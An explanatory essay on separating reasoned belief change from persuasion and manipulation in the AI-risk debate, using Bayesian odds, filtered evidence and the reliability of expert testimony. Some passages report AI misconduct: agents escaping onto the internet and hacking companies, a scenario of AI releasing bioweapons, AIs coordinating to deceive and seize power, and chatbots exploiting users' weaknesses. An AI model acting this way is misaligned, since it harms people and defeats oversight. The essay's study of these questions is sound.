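# Telling reasoned belief change from persuasion in debates about AI risk

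## What separates a reasoned change of mind from being persuaded?

The debate about AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. People who follow the debate sometimes change their minds a lot, towards alarm or towards reassurance. Some have come across new evidence, others have encountered a skilled speaker, a worried friend or a fluent chatbot, and many have encountered both at once. The difference matters to the person, who has to decide whether to keep the new view, and to anyone deciding how much weight to give a shift in opinion.

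In an invented case, Ruth, a pharmacist with no background in computing, thinks there is about a 5% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, a number she half remembers from the news. (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the early 2024 headlines that gave 5% as the view of AI researchers, after a survey of 2,778 of them.) One evening she talks for three hours over dinner with an old friend who works in software and worries a lot about AI. On the way home she notices that her estimate is now nearer 40%. That same month her brother, who had been at 40%, spends an evening with a cheerful engineer and comes home at 5%.

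An observer cannot tell from the numbers alone whether either change was reasoned. Ruth's odds rose nearly thirteenfold, from 1 to 19 up to 2 to 3. Whether three hours of talk can support that depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the things she heard would be if the danger were real than if it were not. An observer would also need to know what the friend told her, whether it was true and what he left out. Her starting point matters too, because someone who has never heard the basic argument has more to learn from it than someone who rejected it years ago. The hardest thing to find out is whether an equally fluent friend with worse arguments would have moved her just as far. All of this also applies to her brother.

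### Credence, evidence, persuasion and rhetoric

Ruth's 5% and 40% are credences. A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, expressed as a percentage or a number from 0 to 1. Evidence is whatever bears on whether a claim is true, so its strength depends on the claim. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly resigned and told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, pointed out that Coxon was well placed to report what people inside those companies think, but that other parts of the warning were speculation or lay outside Coxon's expertise. The interview could therefore be good evidence of what people in the laboratories believe without being good evidence that humans will be gone in five years.

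Persuasion is any communication meant to change what someone believes or does, whether by good means or bad. Rhetoric covers the features of a message that move listeners whether or not its claim is true, such as a confident voice or a good joke. A number can also work this way. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objected that the figure sounds scientific and so lends authority to a claim with no data behind it, but paraphrased the estimate with a deadline of 2030 instead of the next decade.

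Rhetoric has more influence in some settings than in others. In autumn 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed AI risk in open letters after Alexander challenged Pinker to an on-stage debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that such events reduce a complex issue to two options, favour quick put-downs and depend on who buys the tickets. Alexander (2026) agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that in-person debates are bad for truth-seeking, but said his challenge had a different purpose.

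Persuasion can involve good reasoning. Ruth's friend was trying to change her mind, so if he succeeded, he persuaded her, but he may have done it with excellent arguments. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) calls this rational persuasion, which means trying to influence people by "offering reasons they can think about and evaluate". A change of mind can also be unreasoned even if nobody tried to cause it. Ruth could have sat alone with a pile of neutral reports, in a gloomy mood, and become frightened enough to move to 40% without weighing any of them. Whether someone set out to move her and whether she moved for good reasons are separate questions. She might also have moved only partly for good reasons, going from 5% to 15% because of the arguments and the rest of the way because of the look on her friend's face.

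### Process, content and result

Feelings and images often contribute legitimately to a change of mind. This makes it hard to judge a change by its process, counting it as reasoned if it came through the person's own reasoning and suspect if something else caused it. *AI 2027*, a forecast of April 2025 that Alexander co-wrote, has an ending in which an AI seeds major cities with biological weapons, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker (2026) quotes the passage in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* as an example of what to be sceptical about. Suppose the friend reads it aloud to Ruth. It gives her no reason to expect those events, and every added detail makes that exact sequence less probable. Yet it might also make her attend to something real that she had heard about and never weighed. For example, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky,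 So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents got loose from OpenAI onto the internet and, in July 2026, hacked other companies. Robert Noggle writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) that graphic pictures of what smoking does to people are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell the smoker nothing new. A process criterion strict enough to rule out the story would also rule out those pictures.

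Giving reasons and facts is not enough to make a listener's change of mind reasoned, because a speaker who wants a particular conclusion can select only the true facts that support it. Ruth's and her brother's companions could both filter the survey results on AI risk in this way. The cheerful engineer can cite the 5% from the survey of 2,778 researchers. The worried friend can cite a later survey of 1,580, used in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Even one expert can supply figures for both sides. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, among the most cited scientists in the field, calling 10% within twenty years a reasonable number to give governments, and also saying that the risk is really more than 50%.

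Finally, ending up closer to the truth doesn't show that someone reasoned their way there. If catastrophe comes, 40% will have been a better credence than 5%, and if it never comes, Ruth's brother will have been closer. But that would be equally true if Ruth had got the 40% from a fortune-teller. Careful people who follow good evidence also sometimes end up far from the truth. Noggle reports the philosopher Massimo Renzo's view that manipulation can lead people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Someone could manipulate Ruth into the right credence in the same way.

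The criteria fail in different cases, so they are more useful together than apart. In each counterexample, the change of mind did not depend on how good the reasons were. The fortune-teller's client would have believed any number, and the victim of filtered evidence would have reached the opposite conclusion if the speaker had wanted it. A workable standard, then, is that a change of mind is reasoned to the extent that it depends on considerations that bear on whether the claim is true, so that weaker reasons would have produced a smaller change. This is a matter of degree, and it is hard to observe because it depends on how the person would have responded to reasons they were never given.

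### Three accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by getting around or weakening a person's reasoning. This definition is deliberately loose because philosophers have not agreed on a tighter one. Noggle sorts most of their proposals into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

On the bypass account, manipulation changes belief or behaviour without going through deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken literally, this covers almost nothing that happens at a dinner table. Susser and colleagues offer a more usable version, in which manipulation is hidden influence. The manipulator exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, and the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily have noticed. This definition fits the friend who quietly anchors Ruth by mentioning 90% early on, but it fits nagging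 and guilt trips poorly because people notice them. Susser and colleagues reply that these are usually failed attempts at concealment.

The trickery account judges influence by the mental states it produces. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, held that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make them fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something less relevant. The ideal for attention explains what is wrong with filtered evidence, which need not contain any falsehoods. The account is hard to apply to AI risk because whether Ruth's fear suits the situation depends on how dangerous AI is, which is the question in dispute. Some theorists avoid this problem by asking what the speaker regards as a faulty belief or a bad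 reason. On their version, a sincere friend cannot trick Ruth, however poor his arguments, and a sincere engineer cannot trick her brother.

Pressure works by making people worse off if they refuse. In the standard example, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise, without being convinced that it is the best course. People can exert this kind of pressure in both directions over AI, making calm look callous among worried friends or using ridicule to make worry look foolish. Alexander accused Pinker of spreading the message that people who fear AI are paranoid and deserve to be laughed out of the room, which Pinker denied. Such pressure probably acts more directly on what people say than on what they believe. It is much easier to nag someone into signing a petition than into a credence of 40%, unless they begin to avoid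 the arguments that would lose them their friends.

Noggle has since tried to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. Under pressure, the mistake is acting against one's own better judgement. Others, such as Shlomo Cohen, think there is no clear boundary between manipulation and ordinary influence. Finding that the speaker was manipulative also doesn't settle whether the listener's change of mind was reasoned. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. For example, Ruth's friend might have tried every trick he knew while she checked his claims on her phone.

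### The dispute over AI risk

People worried about AI risk start from the observation that AI need not stop at the human level. Bensinger and colleagues, who set out the position of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point to the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They argue that a system better than humans at everything would very likely pursue goals, that with present methods those would very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would therefore be lethal unless governments step in. Alexander argues more simply that each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last, and that one will eventually surpass us. Senior researchers have signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which puts the danger alongside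 pandemics and nuclear war. Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction range from one in five to one in three.

Sceptics mostly accept that AI will do harm, and some expect it to transform the economy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species with a will of its own. Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can know about the world only what observation and experiment have taught it. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, adds that an AI able to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough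 to value it, and that people would have comparably powerful AIs on their side. Franzen considers what humans will do to each other with these systems the greater danger.

### Why AI risk is a hard case

A weather forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after hundreds of such forecasts can check whether it rained about 40% of the time. Ruth will get no such correction. Irving (2026), who puts the chance that we all die at about 50%, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until* that the decisive answers will arrive too late to use. Ten quiet years would not refute a credence of 40% either. Smaller questions do get answered along the way. Alexander reminds Pinker that in 2022 Pinker doubted larger models would overcome their failures at simple arithmetic, which they soon did. But results like that are evidence of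 how capable AI is becoming, and much weaker evidence of what a very capable system would do.

Ruth cannot simply defer to the experts, because their views differ by more than hers changed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think the gap is between two worldviews, each hard to understand for someone committed to the other. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. Climate change had always worried him more, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about extinction by AI than about the climate. He took this as a reason to start thinking about the question rather than to adopt their estimates of the risk.

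Many of the speakers also have something to gain. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, holds that the AI industry itself imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. Alexander replies that experts with no company ties are just as concerned, and that company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies. On the other side, Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, traces much of the recent campaign against AI safety advocates to industry insiders and political groups, but grants that well-funded organisations promote the warnings too. Speakers with something to gain may still be right, but they have a motive to be selective about what they present, and listeners seldom see what they have left out.

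Finally, Ruth could have spent her three hours with a chatbot. Its maker would have had a stake in her conclusion, and the chatbot would have been an example of the technology under discussion. Susser and colleagues, writing before chatbots became common, warned that digital platforms differ from older advertisements because they adjust to each user in real time, using what they have learned about that user's weaknesses. Their definition of manipulation also requires intention, and with a chatbot it is unclear whose intention that would be. The looser definition avoids this problem, because a system that has learned to produce whatever wins people's agreement can weaken Ruth's reasoning whether or not anyone meant it to.

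## When does hearing an argument count as evidence?

If a change of mind is reasoned to the extent that it depends on reasons relevant to the claim, it helps to know how large a change a given reason supports. Bayes' rule answers this for facts, including facts chosen by someone who wants a particular conclusion. It is harder to apply to arguments that contain no new facts, which are common in the debate about AI risk.

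### Bayes' rule in odds form

A credence of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, one chance that the claim is true for every nine that it is false. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the credence unchanged, however vivid the observation, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A Bayesian is someone who always updates in this way, though no human does so perfectly.

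Ruth's move from 5% to 40% needed a ratio of about 12.7. Her brother went the other way, so what the engineer told him had to be 12.7 times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. That is a large ratio for one fact. But the ratios of independent considerations multiply, so ten with a ratio of only 1.3 each come to nearly 14, and three hours is long enough to hear ten. Considerations are independent in this sense if, for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, learning one would not help predict the others. Ten stories of AI systems misbehaving that all come from the same experiment count roughly as one.

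### Filtered evidence

Ruth's colleague Amir gives 10% to the claim that the risk from AI is high rather than low. Suppose, artificially, that there are 20 AI laboratories. Each has a 40% chance of having had a certain kind of serious incident if the risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low, independently of the others. Amir picks one laboratory at random, looks it up and finds an incident. The likelihood ratio is 4, so his odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9 and his credence to about 31%.

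Suppose instead that an advocate of alarm looked up all 20 beforehand and will show Amir one incident if there are any. Amir reads the same report about the same laboratory. But the advocate was nearly certain to find an incident if the risk is high (1 − 0.6²⁰) and had an 88% chance of finding one even if the risk is low (1 − 0.9²⁰). The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.14, so Amir should raise his estimate to no more than 11%.

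If Amir instead knows that this advocate shows every incident, seeing only one counts against the advocate's case, because it means the other 19 laboratories had none.

| How Amir came to see one incident | Probability if risk is high | Probability if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He checked one laboratory at random | 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% |
| An advocate searched 20 and shows exactly one | 99.996% | 88% | 1.14 | 11% |
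| An advocate searched 20 and shows all there are | 0.05% | 27% | 0.002 | 0.02% |

Someone arguing that the risk is low can also select evidence. If a laboratory picked at random turned out to be quiet, that would lower Amir's credence to about 7%. But if someone searched all 20 laboratories for a quiet one, hearing about it should not lower Amir's credence at all, because there is almost sure to be one whether the risk is high or low.

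Listeners seldom know how the speaker chose which fact to present. If Amir thinks it equally likely that the advocate searched all 20 or looked at one at random, the ratio is about 1.4 and his credence rises to 14%, much closer to the 11% for a search than to the 31% for a random look. Even an unconfirmed suspicion of searching should therefore remove most of the fact's effect on his credence.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a coin example to show that the strength of a report as evidence depends on how the speaker chose what to report. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports all the heads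 and only the heads, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. The listener therefore has to consider how probable the report was given the speaker's method, not just how probable it was that those three flips came up heads.

In *The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007), the owner of a sealed box hires a clever arguer to persuade bidders that it contains a diamond. The arguer writes that conclusion at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign in its favour. The conclusion is evidence only of which box owner paid the arguer more, because the arguer would have written it whatever the signs were. A curious inquirer lists all the signs before writing down a probability, so different signs would have led to a different probability. The same dependence on reasons separates a reasoned change of mind from an unreasoned one.

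The facts an arguer presents still count as evidence, even if the arguer's conclusion doesn't. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing unwelcome arguments merely because someone selected them. People who know a debate well usually know their own side's best evidence already. When an opponent makes a selective case, they have no reason to discount it by assuming that their side has further evidence they haven't seen. Someone hearing one side for the first time, as Ruth was, has much more reason to suspect that something is missing.

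People also seem to misjudge evidence in a way that helps selective speakers. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If the same holds in Ruth's dinner conversation, a series of weak facts, with ratios like 1.14, will move her too far, while one strong result may not move her far enough.

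### Disclosure and Bayesian persuasion

A listener who knows that a speaker is holding something back can sometimes infer what it is. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who can withhold information about a product but cannot lie about it, and showed that buyers will expect whatever he withholds to be unfavourable. A salesman with the best possible product will prove its quality, since silence could only make buyers think less of it. Buyers can then infer from silence that the product is not the best, so a salesman with the second-best product also gains by proving its quality. The same reasoning applies to each lower quality in turn, so only a salesman with the worst product has no reason to show proof.

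This reasoning works only if Ruth knows that her friend has the missing information. The seller of a used car certainly knows its mileage, but Ruth's friend may never have looked for reassuring studies about AI risk. Ruth may not know what studies there could be either, so she cannot tell whether he is hiding evidence or unaware of it. If she could tell, she would count any evidence he hid against his case, and his selective use of evidence would do little harm.

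Persuasion is possible even when the speaker hides nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of the truth and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both start with a 30% credence in guilt, so without further evidence the judge acquits. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run, and the judge knows exactly how it works. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result raises the judge's credence to 50%, just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

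The judge has reasoned perfectly, yet the prosecutor has won twice as many convictions as a fully informed judge would give. A campaign group could do something similar with a safety test that every dangerous AI system fails and many harmless ones fail too, if a failed test made readers just worried enough to sign a petition. A company could design a test that every harmless system passes, along with many dangerous ones. In both cases, readers who update correctly would do what the designer wanted more often than they would with a better test.

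The usual remedy is to hear both sides. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on two opposed advocates so that someone has a motive to bring up each piece of evidence. He thinks this works nearly as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers. This approach works less well for questions with many sides, such as AI risk. Kartik, Lee and Suen found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019) that adding advocates can even leave the listener worse off, because when disclosing verifiable information is costly, an advocate may disclose less if others are disclosing.

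### Conservation of expected evidence

Amir can work out how his estimate might change before he hears from the advocate who shows exactly one incident. There is an 89% chance that he will see an incident and raise his estimate to just over 11%. There is an 11% chance that the advocate has nothing to show, in which case Amir's estimate should fall almost to zero. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average exactly 10%, his starting estimate. Yudkowsky calls this conservation of expected evidence. Amir can expect a rise to be more likely than a fall, but then the fall has to be correspondingly bigger. If he expected to come out more worried on average, he would already have a reason to be more worried.

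Many people seem to break this rule when new AI models come out. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes people, including Carlsmith, who expected AI to improve quickly and still became more frightened each time it did. In one of the essay's examples, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their credence in catastrophe should now be 42%. Seeing a scary smart model would raise it by 8 points, and seeing a disappointing one would lower it by 32. But a person who cannot vividly imagine the model might guess 20% and 10% instead, which gives 18% overall, and then jump to 50% when the model turns out to be scary smart, even though they had thought that 80% likely.

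It follows that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their credence will ever become x times as large. At 5%, Ruth should have given herself at most a one in eight chance of ever reaching 40%. If she had told her husband on the way out that this friend always talks her round, she would have been predicting a change that she could not also regard as a reasonable response to evidence. Her brother, starting at 40%, could have given himself up to about a 63% chance of ever falling to 5%. He needed evidence just as strong as Ruth did, but he already thought catastrophe less likely than not, so he had more reason to expect reassuring evidence.

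The rule still allows a credence to rise slowly and predictably. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace in which someone in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and thinks that any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their credence in dying is therefore 8%. If a sign one mile on would announce that there is no waterfall, they should expect to pass the spot, see no sign and go up to 10%. Similarly, a person who thinks advanced AI is probably coming and probably safe could become steadily more worried as it approaches. But the increase in the boat is only two points, and a jump to 50% there would need another explanation.

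Double standards are easier to spot. Carlsmith once overheard someone worried about AI risk say, roughly, that they would accept empirical arguments for being more worried but only theoretical ones for being less worried. If an alarming incident would raise that person's credence, a period when one could have happened but didn't must lower it, at least slightly. Sceptics can make the same mistake. If a sceptic's credence is below 0.1% but would rise above 1% if a leading journal published the case for AI risk, then to be consistent they must think the chance of such a paper ever appearing is less than one in ten.

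Someone who breaks the rule has two credences that don't fit together, but either could be the wrong one. People with a phobia of flying know that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they are on board, but they should not raise it in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts the later self more, because it has seen more, but calls this a judgement call. If the earlier estimate was made carelessly, there is no value in staying consistent with it, and Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and changing the estimate.

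Conservation applies to what a person expects of their own credence, not of other people's. Kartik and colleagues proved that when two people start from different credences, each should expect more informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own view, on average. Suppose the advocate is at 40% and Amir at 10%, and they agree to check one laboratory at random. The advocate should expect Amir to end up at about 12%, and Amir should expect the advocate to come down to about 36%. Both can therefore sincerely urge the other to look at the evidence, and a bystander can learn little about who is right from how confidently they do so.

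### Testing a path of credences

Over a year of listening to podcasts, Amir's credence goes from 10% to 50%, then down to 20%, then up to 60%. An observer who heard none of the podcasts can still check whether these changes look like a response to evidence. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a test. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Since uncertainty cannot fall below zero, expected movement cannot exceed the initial uncertainty.

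For example, the chance that two coin tosses both land heads is 25%, so the starting uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. Half the time the first toss is tails and the credence drops to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to the starting uncertainty.

Amir started with an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. His changes of 40, 30 and 40 points give a movement of 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.41. That is more than four times what a Bayesian could expect, and he is also less certain than when he began. It looks as though each new speaker swayed him in turn.

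But 0.09 is a limit on the average over all the paths a Bayesian might follow, and a single path can go well beyond it, as the luckier coin-tosser's does. By the same mathematics, up to 22% of a Bayesian's paths from 10% could contain as much movement as Amir's. To reject one path at the usual 5% level, Augenblick and Rabin would need a movement above 1.64. A stricter calculation, suggested by a reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay, multiplies together the greatest possible probability of each swing and gives this particular zigzag at most a 4% chance. That would count against Amir if somebody had predicted the zigzag beforehand, but nobody did. Many other paths would have looked just as erratic, and among the thousands of people who follow the debate, a few will have had such a year through honest updating.

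The test works better with more questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied theirs to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event also tended to do so on others, so we might learn more about how Amir changes his mind from his record on elections and wars than from his record on AI alone. Even passing the test would show only that his credences are consistent over time, because someone who updates correctly from a mistaken picture of the world can also pass.

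### Arguments a listener cannot check

Amir could calculate his ratios because he knew how common incidents would be in each case. A listener who hears a long argument from a specialist usually has no comparable information. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Alexander, 2019) describes how Alexander read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This ended when he read other cranks, who were almost as convincing and whose theories contradicted one another. Most of them had to be wrong, so his feeling of conviction was worthless as evidence about ancient history. He decided to believe the professors and ignore clever arguments against them. If false arguments in some field convince a person as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1.

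Alexander makes nearly the opposite case in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it is stronger in the hands of the side that is right. Rhetoric, documentaries and violence are symmetric, because they work equally well for anybody, and a side that relies on them wins only by coincidence. Debate has its advantage only when both people want the conversation, respect each other, stick to the subject and can look things up, with no audience cheering them on. In one of his examples, two research teams had reached opposite results on whether correcting people's false beliefs makes them cling to those beliefs. They designed a larger study together and found that it generally does not. The result was informative to both teams because either could have been proved wrong.

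The two essays disagree less than they seem to, because both depend on how much more often a listener finds an argument convincing when its conclusion is true than when it is false. For Velikovsky's lay readers, there was hardly any difference. For two patient people with a search engine, the difference may be somewhat larger, though Alexander admits that such debate is slow and wins only partial victories. Small advantages add up, so ten independent conversations with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would multiply someone's odds by about six. That is only half of what Ruth's single dinner had to provide.

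Ignoring clever arguments is also a weaker policy for AI risk than for ancient history. Alexander could rely on the archaeologists, but Ruth has no comparable consensus. The policy would have kept her at 5% and her brother at 40%. Alexander also grants that people without this defence, though more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, are the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

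Ruth would do better to treat the claims she can check differently from those she can't. If she confirms that a survey found what her friend claims, she can update on it after allowing for how he chose it. But she cannot check whether a system trained in a certain way would come to pursue goals of its own, and she might well have accepted an equally fluent argument that it would not. Feeling convinced on that point should therefore change her estimate only a little, and if her 40% came mostly from that feeling, it was too high.

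### What a new argument can teach without a new fact

A perfect Bayesian learns nothing from an argument whose premises they already accept, because they have already drawn every conclusion that follows. Real people are uncertain about what their own beliefs imply, which researchers call logical uncertainty, and an argument can reduce that uncertainty much as a proof does for a mathematician. Logical uncertainty also makes it harder to allow for how arguments were selected. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* connects logical uncertainty with a mathematical difficulty for the Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence.

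Carlsmith's own reversal is a good example. In a 2021 report, he estimated a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by 2070, and a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by then. Together these estimates implied a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe if such systems were built. When Carlsmith noticed this, he realised that he would be far more frightened than that figure warranted around machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He had needed no new fact to see the problem, but the arithmetic did not require him to raise that estimate. He could instead have lowered the 65% or decided that 92% was about right.

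Arguments of this kind can also reassure people. On some days Carlsmith finds the case for catastrophe oddly specific, since it seems to require AI systems that have long-term goals, benefit from seizing power, coordinate to deceive people and then rise up together. Suppose Ruth's brother, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, had never broken the story into steps. If he found five steps that all had to happen, and gave each a 70% chance assuming the earlier ones had happened, his estimate would fall to 17%. A worried friend might fairly object that catastrophe could happen in other ways, which, like the brother's reasoning, would add no new facts.

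A conversation can also change which considerations a person has in mind. Carlsmith reports Grace's suggestion that people keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part. Ruth's friend may have reminded her of things she had neglected, or distracted her from things she had previously weighed, and the two would feel much alike to her. If he did only the second, she left dinner with less of her evidence in mind than when she arrived.

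Finally, the quality of an argument can itself be evidence when the speaker has had every chance to find a better one. In a reply to readers of his post on filtered evidence, Yudkowsky says a listener's credence should rise with each point the clever arguer makes, because many more might follow, and drop sharply at "Therefore", because no more will. If Ruth's friend has worried about AI for years and his best case is weak, she has reason to worry less. She has reason to worry more if the case is better than she would expect anyone to make for a false claim, even if she can't follow every step. But this applies only the first time she hears the case. If another friend repeats it more eloquently a month later, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because eloquent people would repeat it whether or not it was sound.

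## When is it reasonable to change one's view of AI risk on someone else's word?

If Ruth cannot check an argument about AI herself, she could take the word of someone better placed to judge it. Testimony is someone's word taken as a reason to believe something. People rely on it for nearly everything, including their own dates of birth, so changing one's mind because of it can be reasonable, depending on whom one believes and about what.

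### Does trust have to be earned?

In "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume argued that our only reason to believe what people tell us is that we have usually found such reports to match the facts. On this view, speakers have to earn trust, and listeners should give less of it to the kinds of speaker and story that have proved wrong before. Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, so listeners should trust a speaker unless they have a reason not to. If trust came from experience, he reasoned, small children would be the hardest people to fool, but they believe almost anything and only gradually learn whom to doubt.

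C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has done the checking Hume's view requires. Someone who believes that maps are generally accurate has compared a few with the ground and taken the rest on other people's word. Jennifer Lackey, in *Learning from Words* (2008), holds that the listener needs a positive reason to trust the speaker and that the speaker's statement must in fact be reliable. Richard Moran's "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005) argues that a speaker does more than provide evidence, as a footprint does, because the speaker also vouches for the statement and takes responsibility for its truth.

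These theories differ less over AI risk than one might expect. Reid's default suits reports of things the speaker has seen, such as what colleagues say over lunch, because speakers usually get them right and others can correct mistakes, but it suits forecasts of catastrophe badly. Even someone who trusts by default has a reason to stop when confident speakers contradict each other. The people at Ruth's dinner contradicted those at her brother's, so she and her brother both now need evidence about the speakers.

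### Choosing between rival experts

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He finds five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice usually can't judge the arguments directly. Goldman suggests watching how the experts handle each other's objections, since an expert who keeps answering them may well understand the subject better. Ruth could read the letters between Pinker and Alexander this way, looking for Alexander's answer to the point about observation and experiment and Pinker's answer to the point about arithmetic. But a quick, confident reply can also reflect an expert's style rather than better understanding.

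When judging someone's credentials, it matters what they are an expert in. A prize for inventing a method of training AI is weak evidence that a person can predict what companies, governments and future systems will do, and many AI researchers have never encountered the basic concepts of AI safety. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) argues that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes of AI systems designing better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. If he is right, nobody is yet an expert on the part of the question that worries people most.

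Survey answers partly support this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was about humans losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. Different respondents answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap, but people also tend to find a more detailed story more likely. Either way, these numbers are too unreliable to do much to settle a disagreement between a worried friend and a calm one.

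Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens when the astronomer said it would. For AI risk, the closest equivalent is a record on smaller questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters (who have proven records on short-term questions) both gave a median 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Anyone will be able to check the outcome in 2030. A good record on such questions would be a reason to trust a forecaster about AI policy, but a weaker reason to trust them about extinction.

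### When many experts count as one

Agreement among experts is persuasive, but its value as evidence depends on how they came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once a novice knows the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement is no further evidence that he is right (its likelihood ratio is 1), because they would have agreed either way.

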